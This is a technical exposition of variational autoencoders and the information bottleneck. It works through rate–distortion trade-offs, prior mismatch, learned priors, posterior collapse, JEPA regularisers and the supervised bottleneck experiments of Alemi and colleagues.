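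The information can't go much higher, because its maximum is log N, which is 11.00 nats for 60,000 images. The two-dimensional latents leave 3.80 nats of uncertainty about which image they encode, as much as an even choice among 45 images. The 20-dimensional latents leave only 0.33 nats, equivalent to a choice among 1.4 images.

We can see the ceiling in the estimator that *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) applies to a text autoencoder. For a latent z sampled from the encoding of sentence i, it takes the logarithm of

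q(z|xᵢ) / [ (1/N) Σⱼ q(z|xⱼ) ]

The sum in the denominator includes sentence i itself, so the ratio can never exceed N, and the estimate can never exceed ln N.

An estimate near the ceiling shows that the codes of the N inputs hardly overlap, but over all possible handwritten digits the 20-dimensional latent might carry well over 11 nats of information. If the average rate were still 20.2 nats, the mismatch would be smaller by however much the information had increased. Some of the 9.53 nats of mismatch may therefore come from gaps between narrow codes that more images would fill.

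The ceiling also affects what limits a code's precision. Suppose the codes already hardly overlap, the noise is small in all 20 dimensions, and the encoder halves every σ. The information barely changes, but the rate rises by nearly ln 2 per dimension, or almost 14 nats in total, and nearly all of the increase is mismatch. On a finite dataset, the prior can thus restrain precision long after the bottleneck's own compression term has stopped. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* describes the gap between rate and information as uncontrolled regularisation beyond the bottleneck objective, which fits this case well.

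*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) notes that the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior disappears at the global optimum if the encoder, decoder and prior are all flexible enough. These are strong conditions. Even when training falls short of this optimum, the free energy minus the entropy of the data is an upper bound on the mismatch, but the bound can be loose. If the 60,000 digits are all different, their entropy is 11.00 nats, so the bound for the 20-dimensional model is about 76 nats, eight times the measured mismatch.

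### Learned priors

An obvious remedy is to let the prior adapt to the latents. The VampPrior, which *VAMP-Diff* (2026) uses in a model of optical pulse recordings, is a mixture of the encoder's own output distributions:

r(z) = (1/K) Σₖ q(z|uₖ)

The K "pseudo-inputs" uₖ are artificial inputs that training adjusts along with the network weights. *VAMP-Diff* gives a practical reason for replacing the unit Gaussian prior. When the latents lie on a curved or otherwise structured surface, samples from N(0, I) can land in regions where the decoder was not trained.

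If the pseudo-inputs were the whole dataset, the prior would equal the aggregate posterior and the rate would equal the mutual information. Hoffman and Johnson considered this prior, and warned that it takes a lot of computation to evaluate and may overfit badly. It may overfit because the rate can't exceed ln N, however precise the codes become, so an autoencoder could memorise 60,000 images at a rate of 11 nats each. The rate would then measure the information in the training set exactly, but it would no longer limit the codes' precision. Using a small number of pseudo-inputs, K, is a compromise between measuring the information exactly and limiting precision.

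Biroli and colleagues built their learned prior by passing a unit Gaussian vector u through an invertible function g to get the latent z. At low temperatures, their simulated magnets have two opposite magnetised states and the latents have two peaks, which a single Gaussian can't match. They call this mismatch an "excess-KL tax". An invertible function leaves mutual information unchanged, so they can describe the same model as one with a unit Gaussian prior on u and the decoder d(x|g(u)). So a Gaussian prior doesn't limit what a model can represent if the decoder is flexible enough. However, an encoder that is Gaussian in z is generally not Gaussian in u, so the restriction comes from using a Gaussian prior and a Gaussian encoder together.

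Other recent models fit the prior with a separate loss. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses flow matching, which learns a velocity field that connects the aggregate posterior to a simple starting distribution. This avoids computing the prior's log-density, which would require solving a differential equation many times. But the flow-matching loss isn't the rate, so fitting the prior well doesn't by itself bound the information.

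A prior can also depend on some context C, such as a class label or the visible part of an image. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) derives that, for a fixed encoder, the best such prior is the aggregate posterior within each context. The rate is then a bound on I(X;Z|C), the information that the latent adds to the context. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* shows that penalising I(X;Z|C) doesn't control the total information I(X;Z). If C is one of ten equally common digit classes and the latent copies the class, I(X;Z|C) is zero while I(X;Z) is 2.303 nats.

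### The implicit prior of a β-VAE

Changing β has an effect similar to changing the prior. Hoffman, Riquelme and Johnson argue in *The Beta VAE's Implicit Prior* (2017) that training with β below 1 is equivalent to approximate maximum-likelihood training with a prior that depends on the aggregate posterior, except that the loss ignores the prior's normalising constant.

We can see how such a prior arises by looking at the mismatch term. Take the geometric mixture

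s(z) = q(z)^(1−β) · r(z)^β

The average of log( q(z)/s(z) ) under q(z) is exactly β KL( q(z) || r(z) ). Reducing the weight on the mismatch therefore works like moving the prior partway towards the latents. This also reduces the weight on the information, but that makes little difference when the information is already at its ceiling.

The mixture s(z) integrates to less than 1 unless q(z) and r(z) are equal, so we have to rescale it to get a proper prior, and the rescaling reduces the mismatch further. In the doubled code from the earlier example, q(z) is N(0, 4). With β = 0.5, the implicit prior is N(0, 1.6). The weighted mismatch in the loss is 0.403 nats, but the mismatch with the implicit prior is only 0.292. Hoffman and colleagues estimated the rescaling constant and used it to show that models with β below 1 can give test data a higher likelihood than standard variational autoencoders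 do. Lowering β changes both how heavily the loss penalizes information and the distribution against which we should judge the code.

For β above 1, a different rearrangement is more useful:

β KL( q(z|x) || r(z) ) = average of log( q(z|x) / r(z)^β ) − (β − 1) × entropy of q(z|x)

For a unit Gaussian, r(z)^β is proportional to N(0, I/β), so setting β = 4 acts like using a prior with half the standard deviation and adding a reward for noise in the encoder. The narrower prior by itself only rescales the latent, so the additional compression comes from the reward for noise.

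### Dependence between dimensions and mismatch within them

The coordinates of a unit Gaussian are independent, so we can split the prior mismatch once more:

KL( q(z) || r(z) ) = KL( q(z) || Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) || r(zⱼ) )

The first part is the total correlation, which is zero only when the latent dimensions are independent over the dataset. (Biroli and colleagues use the same quantity to measure correlations in the data that a latent fails to explain.) The second part compares each dimension separately with N(0, 1).

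Suppose two latent dimensions each follow N(0, 1) but have a correlation of 0.8. The total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.64) = 0.511 nats, and there is no mismatch within either dimension. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The total correlation is now zero, but the mismatches within the dimensions are 0.106 and 0.405 nats, which also add up to 0.511. The sum stays the same because rotation doesn't change a unit Gaussian. This symmetry matters later for whether single latents match single factors of the data. A high total correlation may therefore depend on the choice of axes, and removing it need not reduce the rate.

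### Do encoders tend towards normal codes anyway?

Several papers from 2026 study encoders whose latents approach a unit Gaussian without a variational loss. The encoders are part of joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the latent of one view of an image from the latent of another, with no pixel decoder. Such a network could reduce its prediction error to zero by giving every image the same latent. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) discourages this with a term called SIGReg, which projects a batch of latents onto random directions and penalises projections that don't look like samples from N(0, 1).

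*Var-JEPA* (2026) explains that the penalty in a variational autoencoder applies to each input and includes both the information the latents carry about the inputs and the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. SIGReg acts only on the aggregate posterior and penalizes only the mismatch. Latents can match N(0, I) perfectly over the dataset even when each one identifies its image, so a Gaussian distribution of latents isn't evidence of compression.

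*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* argues that the preference for normal codes follows directly from the bottleneck principle. It argues that, without labels, an encoder should favour no region of the set of possible predictions over K classes, so its codes should be uniform over that set. We can generate uniform codes by drawing 2K standard normal variables, squaring them, adding the squares in pairs, and dividing each sum by the total. A unit Gaussian in 2K dimensions is therefore a convenient substitute for the uniform distribution.

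The construction is correct, but the preference for normal codes comes from the additional assumption of uniformity, not from the bottleneck objective. The same paper notes that the objective stays the same under any invertible relabelling of the latent. For example, we can turn any continuous one-dimensional latent into a standard normal one by stretching and squeezing its axis, without changing its information about X or Y.

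The paper also estimates that the Gaussian version carries K ln 2π nats of extra information, because each pair of normal variables has an angle that the prediction ignores. For ten classes this is 18.4 nats. But ln 2π is the entropy of a uniform angle in radians, and it would be zero if we measured angles in full turns. The information the angles actually carry depends on the encoder's noise.

The paper's experiment gives only weak evidence about the prior's effect. On 28 × 28 images of clothing in ten classes, a bottleneck classifier with a Gaussian encoder and the N(0, I) prior reached an accuracy of about 90.7% at its best β. A classifier that estimated the information from each batch, without a fixed prior, reached about 91.4%. The two classifiers also differed in encoder type and loss, and each setting had only one training run, so we can't attribute the difference in accuracy to the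 prior.

*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) gives conditions under which a joint-embedding loss is itself a free energy. The theorem assumes that the encoder's noise is constant and that SIGReg has succeeded in making the latents Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The loss is then an exact information bottleneck and still an upper bound on surprise.

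They also explain why matching the mean and covariance isn't enough. Suppose a one-dimensional latent is near +1 half the time and near −1 the other half, with noise of σ = 0.1. Its mean is 0 and its variance is about 1. It can carry at most 0.693 nats, but if we assumed it was Gaussian, we would calculate ½ ln 101, or 2.31 nats. An entropy estimate based only on the covariance is an upper bound, so raising the estimate needn't raise the information the latent carries.

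The theorem also implies that if the noise is constant and the latents follow N(0, I) before we add it, the information is ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) per dimension for every encoder that meets the conditions. This is a drawback because training can then choose between these encoders only by their prediction error, and can't trade that error against compression. The encoders in use are deterministic, so the noise is only a way to interpret the loss. Arnez and Gomez-Villa checked the algebra by computer and left experiments to later work.

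*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) casts doubt on the condition that SIGReg succeeds. In its experiments, batches of 256 latents were confined to 48 of 64 dimensions and adjusted to lower the SIGReg penalty. SIGReg's test accepted all of these batches as Gaussian, along with 90% of batches confined to 32 dimensions. With noise of σ = 0.1, each missing dimension would add about 1.8 nats to the prior mismatch, so a code missing 16 dimensions could pass the test with a mismatch of about 30 nats. Latents from LeJEPA's actual training also occupied far fewer effective dimensions than were available.

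Das and Chaudhari then tested whether a closer match to a Gaussian helps. In a unit Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. They trained encoders on 100 classes of photographs and measured how well a linear classifier could use the latents, averaging over three runs:

| Penalty on the latents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Lengths, directions and their independence | 79.98% |
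| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% |

The best result came from dropping one of the requirements for a Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari attribute this to the prediction term, which favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images and so makes length depend on direction. The experiment counts against the idea that good encoders become Gaussian without being constrained to. It doesn't show that N(0, I) is a bad prior for an autoencoder, because accuracy isn't a measure of information and these networks have no variational loss.

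The theoretical case for equal variance in every direction is also limited. Das and Chaudhari point out that LeJEPA's optimality result concerns the worst case over all possible later tasks, whereas natural tasks have structure. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) adds that no fixed covariance is canonical when the geometry of the task is unknown. Treating every direction alike is an assumption of symmetry, both in SIGReg and in the prior of a variational autoencoder.

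## Is there a trade-off when the latent must reconstruct its own input?

In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the target is the input. The exact identity for D + βR holds for any target, so we can set Y = X in it. The information about the target and the information about the input are then the same quantity, and their terms combine:

D + βR = H(X) + (β − 1) I(X;Z) + decoder mismatch + β × prior mismatch

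At β = 1, the information term cancels, and the loss is the entropy of the data plus the two mismatches. Both mismatches can be zero whether the latent stores everything about the input or nothing. If the mismatches stay fixed, storing more information lowers the loss when β is below 1 and raises it when β is above 1. No value of β makes a moderate amount of information the unique best choice, although finding such an amount is the usual purpose of a bottleneck.

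In 2016, Alemi and colleagues penalised information about the index of the data point. This doesn't restore the trade-off, because on a fixed dataset the latent carries as much information about the index as about the input.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove a more general result about targets that are a function of the input, with the input itself as the extreme case. For any such target, I(Z;Y) can't exceed I(X;Z) or H(Y), and some codes reach both limits. The best achievable I(Z;Y), plotted against I(X;Z), is therefore a straight line of slope 1 up to H(Y). At β = 1, every code on that line has the same score. For every β between 0 and 1, the best code is the one at the top of the line, which keeps everything about the target and nothing else. Varying β therefore can't trace out the points between the line's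 two ends.

They also show that some of the tied codes are trivial. In the earlier example, X is a whole number from 1 to 8. A code that records whether X is odd or even carries one bit about X. So does a code that reports the exact value of X with probability 1/3 and is otherwise blank. With Y = X, the bottleneck objective gives both codes the same score at every β, although only the odd-or-even code summarises X.

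Penalising the square of the information removes the tie. The score with Y = X becomes I − βI², which peaks at I = 1/(2β), so each β selects its own amount of information (up to H(X)). *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) develops this approach for convex penalties in general. The free-energy loss has no such penalty, so if it selects a particular amount of information, the mismatches must be the reason.

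### Fixed and learned decoder noise

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let x follow N(0, 1), let the prior be N(0, 1), and let the decoder output a Gaussian whose mean depends on z and whose variance is τ². Consider encoders z = ax + noise for which a² and the noise variance add up to 1. The latents then match the prior exactly, so the rate equals the information. If v is the average squared error of the best reconstruction, then

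R = ½ ln(1/v)

D = ½ ln(2πτ²) + v/(2τ²)

For β = 1, the table compares a decoder with τ² fixed at 0.25 to one that adjusts τ² to suit each encoder. All values except the squared error are in nats.

| Squared error v | Rate | Distortion, τ² = 0.25 | Loss, τ² = 0.25 | Loss, τ² learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.226 | 2.226 | 1.419 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 1.226 | 1.572 | 1.419 |
| 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.726 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
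| 0.1 | 1.151 | 0.426 | 1.577 | 1.419 |

With fixed noise, the optimum has a squared error of 0.25 and a rate of 0.693 nats. For other values of β, minimizing D + βR over v gives v = βτ², as long as this is below 1. The encoder depends on β and τ² only through their product, so doubling β has the same effect on it as doubling the decoder's variance.

There is a trade-off, and it comes from the decoder mismatch. The entropy H(X) is 1.419 nats and the prior mismatch is zero in every row, so any loss above 1.419 nats is decoder mismatch. The decoder's variance is fixed at 0.25, so the loss rises if the latent carries too little information and the mean squared error exceeds 0.25, or if it carries too much and the error falls below 0.25. At β = 2, the optimum moves to a squared error of 0.5, where the 0.347-nat reduction in information outweighs the 0.153 nats of decoder mismatch.

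When the noise variance τ² is learned, its best value equals the squared error, and the loss is 1.419 nats for every τ² up to 1. The rate R rises from zero at τ² = 1 without limit as τ² approaches zero, so minimizing the loss at β = 1 doesn't determine the rate. For other values of β, the loss is 1.419 + (β − 1)R. At β = 0.9 it keeps falling as R grows, and at β = 1.1 it is lowest when R is zero.

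Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) make the same connection for neural networks in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, noting that for any β, some decoder variance and learning rate give exactly the same weight updates. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) gives the equivalent variance as β/2 for the β-VAEs in common use. This agrees with the formula above if the loss uses the plain squared error, without the ½ from the Gaussian log-density, because τ² is then ½. In that paper's experiments, learning the variance led to values close to those from tuning β by hand, and gave a better variational bound than the best hand-tuned run.

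Learned noise can settle on a useful value when the latent has fewer dimensions than the data, as is usual in autoencoders. The loss in the example is flat, but the example has one latent dimension for one data dimension. Lucas and colleagues analyse linear autoencoders whose decoder uses the same variance for every data dimension. At the best solution, the learned variance is the average variance of the directions that the latent leaves out.

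Suppose the data have two independent Gaussian coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.25, and the latent has one dimension. The best latent encodes the first coordinate, so the decoder must model the second as noise alone, and the learned τ² is 0.25. The same τ² applies to the first coordinate, which brings the rate back to 0.693 nats. The rate therefore depends on a coordinate that the latent carries no information about. If we gave each coordinate its own learned variance, the tie would return.

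Learned noise causes a different problem on a finite set of continuous data points. In *InfoVAE*, Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) consider a dataset with only two values, −1 and 1, and a flexible decoder that learns its variance. They prove that the free energy then has no lower limit, even at β = 1. The encoder can move the two codes further apart and reduce their noise while the decoder's variance shrinks towards zero, and the distortion falls faster than the rate rises. They also trained networks on these two points and saw the codes move away from the centre of the prior. In the earlier example, the loss couldn't fall below 1.419 nats because x had a continuous distribution with a finite entropy.

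### The rate–distortion plane

In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi and colleagues plot each model as a point, with its rate on one axis and its distortion on the other. They start from the two bounds derived earlier, with the input as the target:

H(X) − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

Together, the bounds imply that D + R can't be less than H(X). For discrete data, the distortion can't be negative, so every model lies on or above the straight line from (R = 0, D = H(X)) to (R = H(X), D = 0).

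At one end of this line is what Alemi and colleagues call the autodecoding limit, where the decoder reproduces the distribution of the data without using the latent. At the other end is the autoencoding limit, where the latent identifies the input exactly. Every model on the line has a free energy of H(X), so we can't determine how much the latent stores from the free energy or the likelihood of the data.

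Real networks can't reach every point on the line. The best models in a given family form a curve above it, and minimising D + βR selects the point where this curve has slope −β. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1, so it is trained to reach the point of slope −1. Where this point lies depends heavily on the encoder, decoder and prior, so its rate depends on the chosen networks as well as the data. If part of the curve is straight, no value of β can single out a point within that part.

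Alemi and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with a known answer. A hidden binary variable with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 determined the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and they sorted draws from it into 30 bins. The observation contained 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable. The model had a latent with 30 possible values, a learned prior, and enough flexibility to reach either end of the line.

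Training with the ordinary loss reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but the rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise

D + |R* − R|

with a target rate R* of 0.5 nats. This model also reproduced the data, with a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its latents formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. The experiment shows that a low free energy doesn't guarantee an informative latent. However, recovering the hidden variable required knowing in advance how much information to ask for.

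For handwritten digits with black or white pixels, they combined two encoders, two decoders and three priors into 12 architectures and plotted 209 training runs. The more powerful decoder was autoregressive, which means that it predicts each pixel from the pixels before it as well as from the latent. The lowest free energy in all these runs was 80.2 nats, at a rate of zero. One architecture, with the autoregressive decoder and a VampPrior, gave these results in nats:

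| β | Rate | Distortion | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 |

The last two models differ by only 0.3 nats in free energy, but one reconstructs a similar digit and the other ignores its input. At β = 1.1, for instance, the model reconstructed an image of an 8 as a 3.

At the higher rates, real models are far from the ideal line. The information in the latent can't exceed the entropy of the data, which is at most 80.2 nats, so at least 75 of the 156 nats at β = 0.1 are prior mismatch. Alemi and colleagues also suspect that the priors weren't powerful enough, even though this model's prior was learned.

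The paper is inconsistent about how often the ordinary loss gives a result like the third row. According to the main text, one of the 12 architectures at β = 1 encodes a digit's identity and leaves its details to the decoder, but according to the appendix, none does. Either way, such results were rare without changing β or the architecture.

The near-tie was even clearer on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Fourteen models had free energies below 91.2 nats, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. The best model, which used a fixed Gaussian prior and β = 1, had a free energy of 90.37 nats and a rate of only 0.77 nats. Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately because their sum hides these differences.

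### Why trained models ignore the latent

Posterior collapse occurs when the latent carries no information about the input and the rate is zero. It can also be partial, affecting only some latent dimensions. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *λ-VAE* lists reweighted penalties, explicit matching of the aggregate posterior and richer encoder distributions among the proposed solutions.

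We can see why the latent collapses when the decoder is powerful by considering ten-pixel images that are either all black or all white, with equal probability. The entropy of such an image is 0.693 nats. If the latent is empty, a decoder that predicts each pixel separately from the latent has a distortion of 6.931 nats, because each of the ten pixels contributes 0.693. Encoding the colour in the latent adds at least 0.693 nats to the rate but removes all of this distortion. An autoregressive decoder can predict the last nine pixels by copying the first, so its distortion is only 0.693 nats with an empty latent, and using the latent can't lower its total loss.

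Zhao and colleagues make the general argument that if the decoder can match the data distribution for every z, and the encoder returns the prior for every x, then both the generative model and the approximate posterior are exact. The free energy is then at its global minimum, so a more informative solution cannot lower the loss.

With a Gaussian encoder and a unit Gaussian prior, the loss favours collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, point out that for some data, the encoder's outputs may average to the prior only if each output equals the prior. This is always true for a finite training set, because a finite mixture of different Gaussians is never exactly Gaussian. Only a collapsed latent therefore has zero prior mismatch. If the decoder can model the data perfectly without the latent, collapse is the only optimum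 at β = 1.

Models with weak decoders can also collapse if the decoder's fixed noise is too large, because they can treat variation in the data as noise instead of using the latent. Lucas and colleagues show this for linear autoencoders, where the variational bound adds no local optima beyond those of the exact likelihood. They show that collapsed solutions that could be stable under fixed noise become saddle points when the noise variance is learned, so training can escape them.

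Li and colleagues argue that collapse occurs in nonlinear networks with Gaussian decoders when the decoder's variance exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. In the one-dimensional example above, this threshold is τ² = 1, where the optimal rate ½ ln(1/τ²) reaches zero. They tested the threshold on eight-dimensional Gaussian data with a largest variance of 1, using networks with two hidden layers and four latent dimensions. The rate fell to zero at τ² = 1, as predicted.

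The threshold doesn't correctly predict for all data whether the best solution is collapsed. Suppose x is about 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 1, and let τ² = 2. A collapsed model has a squared error of 1, which adds 0.25 nats to the loss. An encoder can instead output the prior when x is 0 and N(4.5, 0.16) when x is 10. Its average rate is about 0.11 nats, and a decoder that switches its output at z = 3.3 leaves an error that adds about 0.01 nats. The informative solution is therefore better by about 0.13 nats, even though τ² is twice the threshold. The threshold does mark where small departures from the collapsed state stop reducing the loss, so training that starts near that state may never reach the better solution.

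### Remedies for collapse

The simplest remedy is to lower β. Alemi and colleagues recommend it for autoregressive decoders, and the table for digits shows that it works. However, it gives little control over the rate. On a perfectly straight rate–distortion line, any β below 1 moves the optimum from anywhere on the line to the autoencoding limit, so reaching a moderate rate depends on the networks' imperfections. Lucas and colleagues add that a small β worsens the variational bound, so researchers must choose between models by their performance on a later task.

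A rate target avoids this problem in principle, but the penalty needs enough weight. On the ideal line, D = H(X) − R, so the loss D + |R* − R| equals H(X) − R* for every rate at or above R*. Minimizing this loss therefore rules out rates below R*, but it rules out higher rates only if we multiply the penalty by a number above 1. *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) makes the related criticism that favouring a particular rate doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it.

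Annealing starts training with a β of 0 and gradually raises it to 1. Alemi and colleagues obtained informative latents on Omniglot with annealing and autoregressive decoders, but Lucas and colleagues found that latents typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed. One possible explanation is that annealing changes the course of training but not the final loss function. It can help a model settle on one of many solutions with nearly equal loss, but it can't preserve an informative latent if the fixed noise gives collapse a clearly lower loss.

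Other methods set a minimum rate. With "free bits", training ignores the rate penalty in any latent dimension whose rate is below a threshold. Lucas and colleagues mention reports that free bits make training less stable. Delta-VAEs choose the families of encoders and priors so that the encoder can never exactly match the prior.

Zhao and colleagues change the loss so that information and prior mismatch have separate weights. In the notation used here, their InfoVAE loss is

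H(X) − α I(X;Z) + decoder mismatch + λ × prior mismatch

A positive α rewards information, and λ controls how closely the aggregate posterior must match the prior. The β-VAE has α = 1 − β and λ = β, so raising β to improve the match with the prior also penalises information. InfoVAE removes this connection. We can't compute the loss in this form, but it equals

D + (1 − α) R + (α + λ − 1) × prior mismatch

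At α = 1, the rate drops out. Zhao and colleagues replaced the remaining mismatch term with the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions and can be estimated from samples.

Zhao and colleagues tested this loss on handwritten digits with an autoregressive decoder, setting α = 1 and λ = 1000. With the ordinary loss, the latents contained almost no information about the images, and a classifier trained on them did no better than chance. The InfoVAE latents were informative, and the estimated negative log-likelihood fell from 82.75 to 80.76 nats, so the model used its latent without fitting the data less well. But when α is positive and the data are continuous, the new loss rewards information without limit. They relied on keeping the encoder's noise from vanishing, so the amount of information again depended on a restriction outside the information term.

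### Rate–distortion or bottleneck?

Most practical autoencoders do have a trade-off, but it comes from the decoder's assumptions about error, which the bottleneck objective doesn't contain. No practical autoencoder has unlimited networks, and most have a decoder that treats pixels as independent given the latent, a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise, or often both. These restrictions make the loss higher for some reconstructions than for others, so the loss has an optimum at a moderate rate, as in the worked example with τ² = 0.25. A defender of the bottleneck reading can cite this optimum, but rate–distortion theory, in which someone chooses how to measure error, describes it more accurately.

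*A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes training for both autoencoders and information bottleneck models as minimising a rate plus a weighted distortion. (Its β multiplies the distortion, so it corresponds to 1/β here.) For an autoencoder, the distortion is a chosen measure of reconstruction error, such as squared error. For the information bottleneck, it is KL( p(y|x) || p(y|z) ), which depends on how the target relates to the input. The survey repeats the claim that the two objectives are equivalent when the distortion is the negative log-likelihood of the reconstruction, but its definitions support only the narrower claim that the two losses have the same form and generally measure distortion differently.

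When the target is the input, the bottleneck's distortion becomes −log p(x|z), which depends on how well the latent identifies x, not on how similar x is to the other candidates. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0, 1, 10 or 11, and the latent takes one of two values. One code groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, while another groups 0 with 10 and 1 with 11. Both leave two equally likely candidates for x, so their bottleneck distortion is 0.693 nats. With a Gaussian decoder and τ² = 1, however, the first code's squared error of 0.25 adds 0.125 nats to the distortion, while the second's squared error of 25 adds 12.5 nats.

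The first grouping is a sensible choice, but the Gaussian decoder favours it because of squared error. Tishby and colleagues introduced a separate target so that nobody would have to choose a distortion measure. Fertig, Arbabi and Alemi (2018), in *β-VAEs can retain label information even at high compression*, observe that an objective that maximises I(X;Z) up to a ceiling doesn't distinguish important information from other information.

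Wu and colleagues present a theorem that, for any tolerated distortion, the information a latent needs for a decoder to produce the reconstruction is at least the minimum given by Shannon's rate–distortion theory, and equals that minimum if the decoder is invertible. We can therefore trace an upper bound on the true rate–distortion curve by training at many values of β. A recent variant, the Multi-Rate VAE, learns how its weights should change with β and traces the whole curve in one training run.

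The survey tests this on a five-dimensional Gaussian source with squared error, for which the true curve is known. An autoencoder with Gaussian latents reproduced the curve even at high rates, where two other neural methods began to deviate from it. Wu and colleagues explain that the optimal reconstructions are Gaussian in this case, so the model family contains the exact solution. For other data, a unit Gaussian prior can make the measured rate too high. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) addresses this by replacing the encoder's Gaussian noise with noise for which the mutual information has an exact formula. The loss then contains the mutual information itself instead of an upper bound on it, but the user must still choose the distortion.

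## What changes when the latent must predict something other than its input?

Suppose the target Y is a label, a second view of the same object, or the next observation in a sequence. The latent depends on the target only through the input, so we can split the information it stores into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The first part is information about the target. The second is what the latent would still reveal about the input to someone who already knew the target. With this split, the exact identity becomes

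D + βR = H(Y) − (1 − β) I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z|Y) + decoder mismatch + β × prior mismatch

For β between 0 and 1, relevant information lowers the loss and irrelevant information raises it. In an autoencoder, the irrelevant information is always zero, because once we know X there is nothing left to learn about it. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* builds its training losses on a version of this split, which it credits to Fischer's "conditional entropy bottleneck".

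### A definite meaning for "relevant"

In an earlier example, one code grouped 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, and a second grouped 0 with 10 and 1 with 11. The bottleneck objective gave them the same loss when x was its own target. Suppose the target is instead whether x is even. Both codes still store 0.693 nats about x, but only the second code's information is relevant to the target. At β = 0.1 and with no mismatch, the second code's loss is 0.069 nats and the first's is 0.762. If the target is whether x exceeds 5, the two losses swap. The choice of target determines which code is better, so no measure of error on x is needed.

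A noisy target also makes a moderate amount of information the best choice. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, restate the known solution for Gaussian variables. If x and y are standard normal with correlation ρ, the best code is αx plus noise of variance 1, where, in the notation used here,

α² = (ρ² − β) / ( β (1 − ρ²) )

for β below ρ², and α = 0 otherwise. With ρ² = 0.8, the input carries 0.805 nats about the target, and the best codes are as follows.

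| β | Information about the input (nats) | Information about the target (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.458 |
| 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 2.165 | 0.779 |

These latents are Gaussian, so we can rescale them to match N(0, 1), and a Gaussian decoder with the right variance is exact. Both mismatches are then zero, so the free-energy loss with a unit Gaussian prior is exactly a bottleneck loss. As ρ² approaches 1, y becomes a copy of x and α² grows without limit for every β below 1, which is the same problem the autoencoder has.

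### The supervised experiments of 2016

Alemi and colleagues tested the supervised loss on handwritten digits with the prior N(0, I). The encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a 256-dimensional latent, and the decoder was a logistic regression. They compared the model with an ordinary network and with three other ways to reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off random units during training, the confidence penalty discourages overconfident predictions, and label smoothing makes the training labels slightly uncertain.

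| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.38% |
| Dropout | 1.34% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% |
| Variational bottleneck, β = 0.001 | 1.13% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so the bottleneck classified 25 more correctly than the ordinary network did. It beat the best earlier result for the confidence penalty, a 1.17% error rate, by only four images. Alemi and colleagues trained on all 60,000 training and validation images, which left no separate images for choosing β, so the bottleneck's 1.13% error rate may be slightly optimistic. They claimed only that the loss was a decent regulariser.

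Results were best with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was about 10 to 100 bits. At lower β, the encoder's noise shrank towards zero and the network overfitted. Above 0.01, the error rose sharply.

For ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a new encoder and decoder on the features of a network that already classified 80.4% of the test photographs correctly. The best accuracy was 80.12%, at β = 0.01 and a rate of about 45 bits. With β = 0 the accuracy was 78.87% and the rate exceeded 10,000 bits, and a deterministic network reached 78.75%. Specifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, so 45 bits is a fairly tight code. However, the 10,000-bit figure is the loose upper bound discussed earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much information the penalty removed. The original network had also learned its features using the labels,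 so this experiment didn't test whether the bottleneck could find the relevant parts of a raw photograph.

Alemi and colleagues also reported that their classifiers resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong classification. An attack designed to get 30 photographs classified as "soccer ball" succeeded on all 30 against the deterministic network, but on only 17 against the bottleneck classifier. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because the bottleneck classifiers kept a surprising amount of accuracy on digits even as β approached zero, while the same kind of attack reduced the deterministic network's accuracy to zero. They suggest that the Gaussian latent itself helps, because averaging over its noise makes the classifier approximately quadratic.

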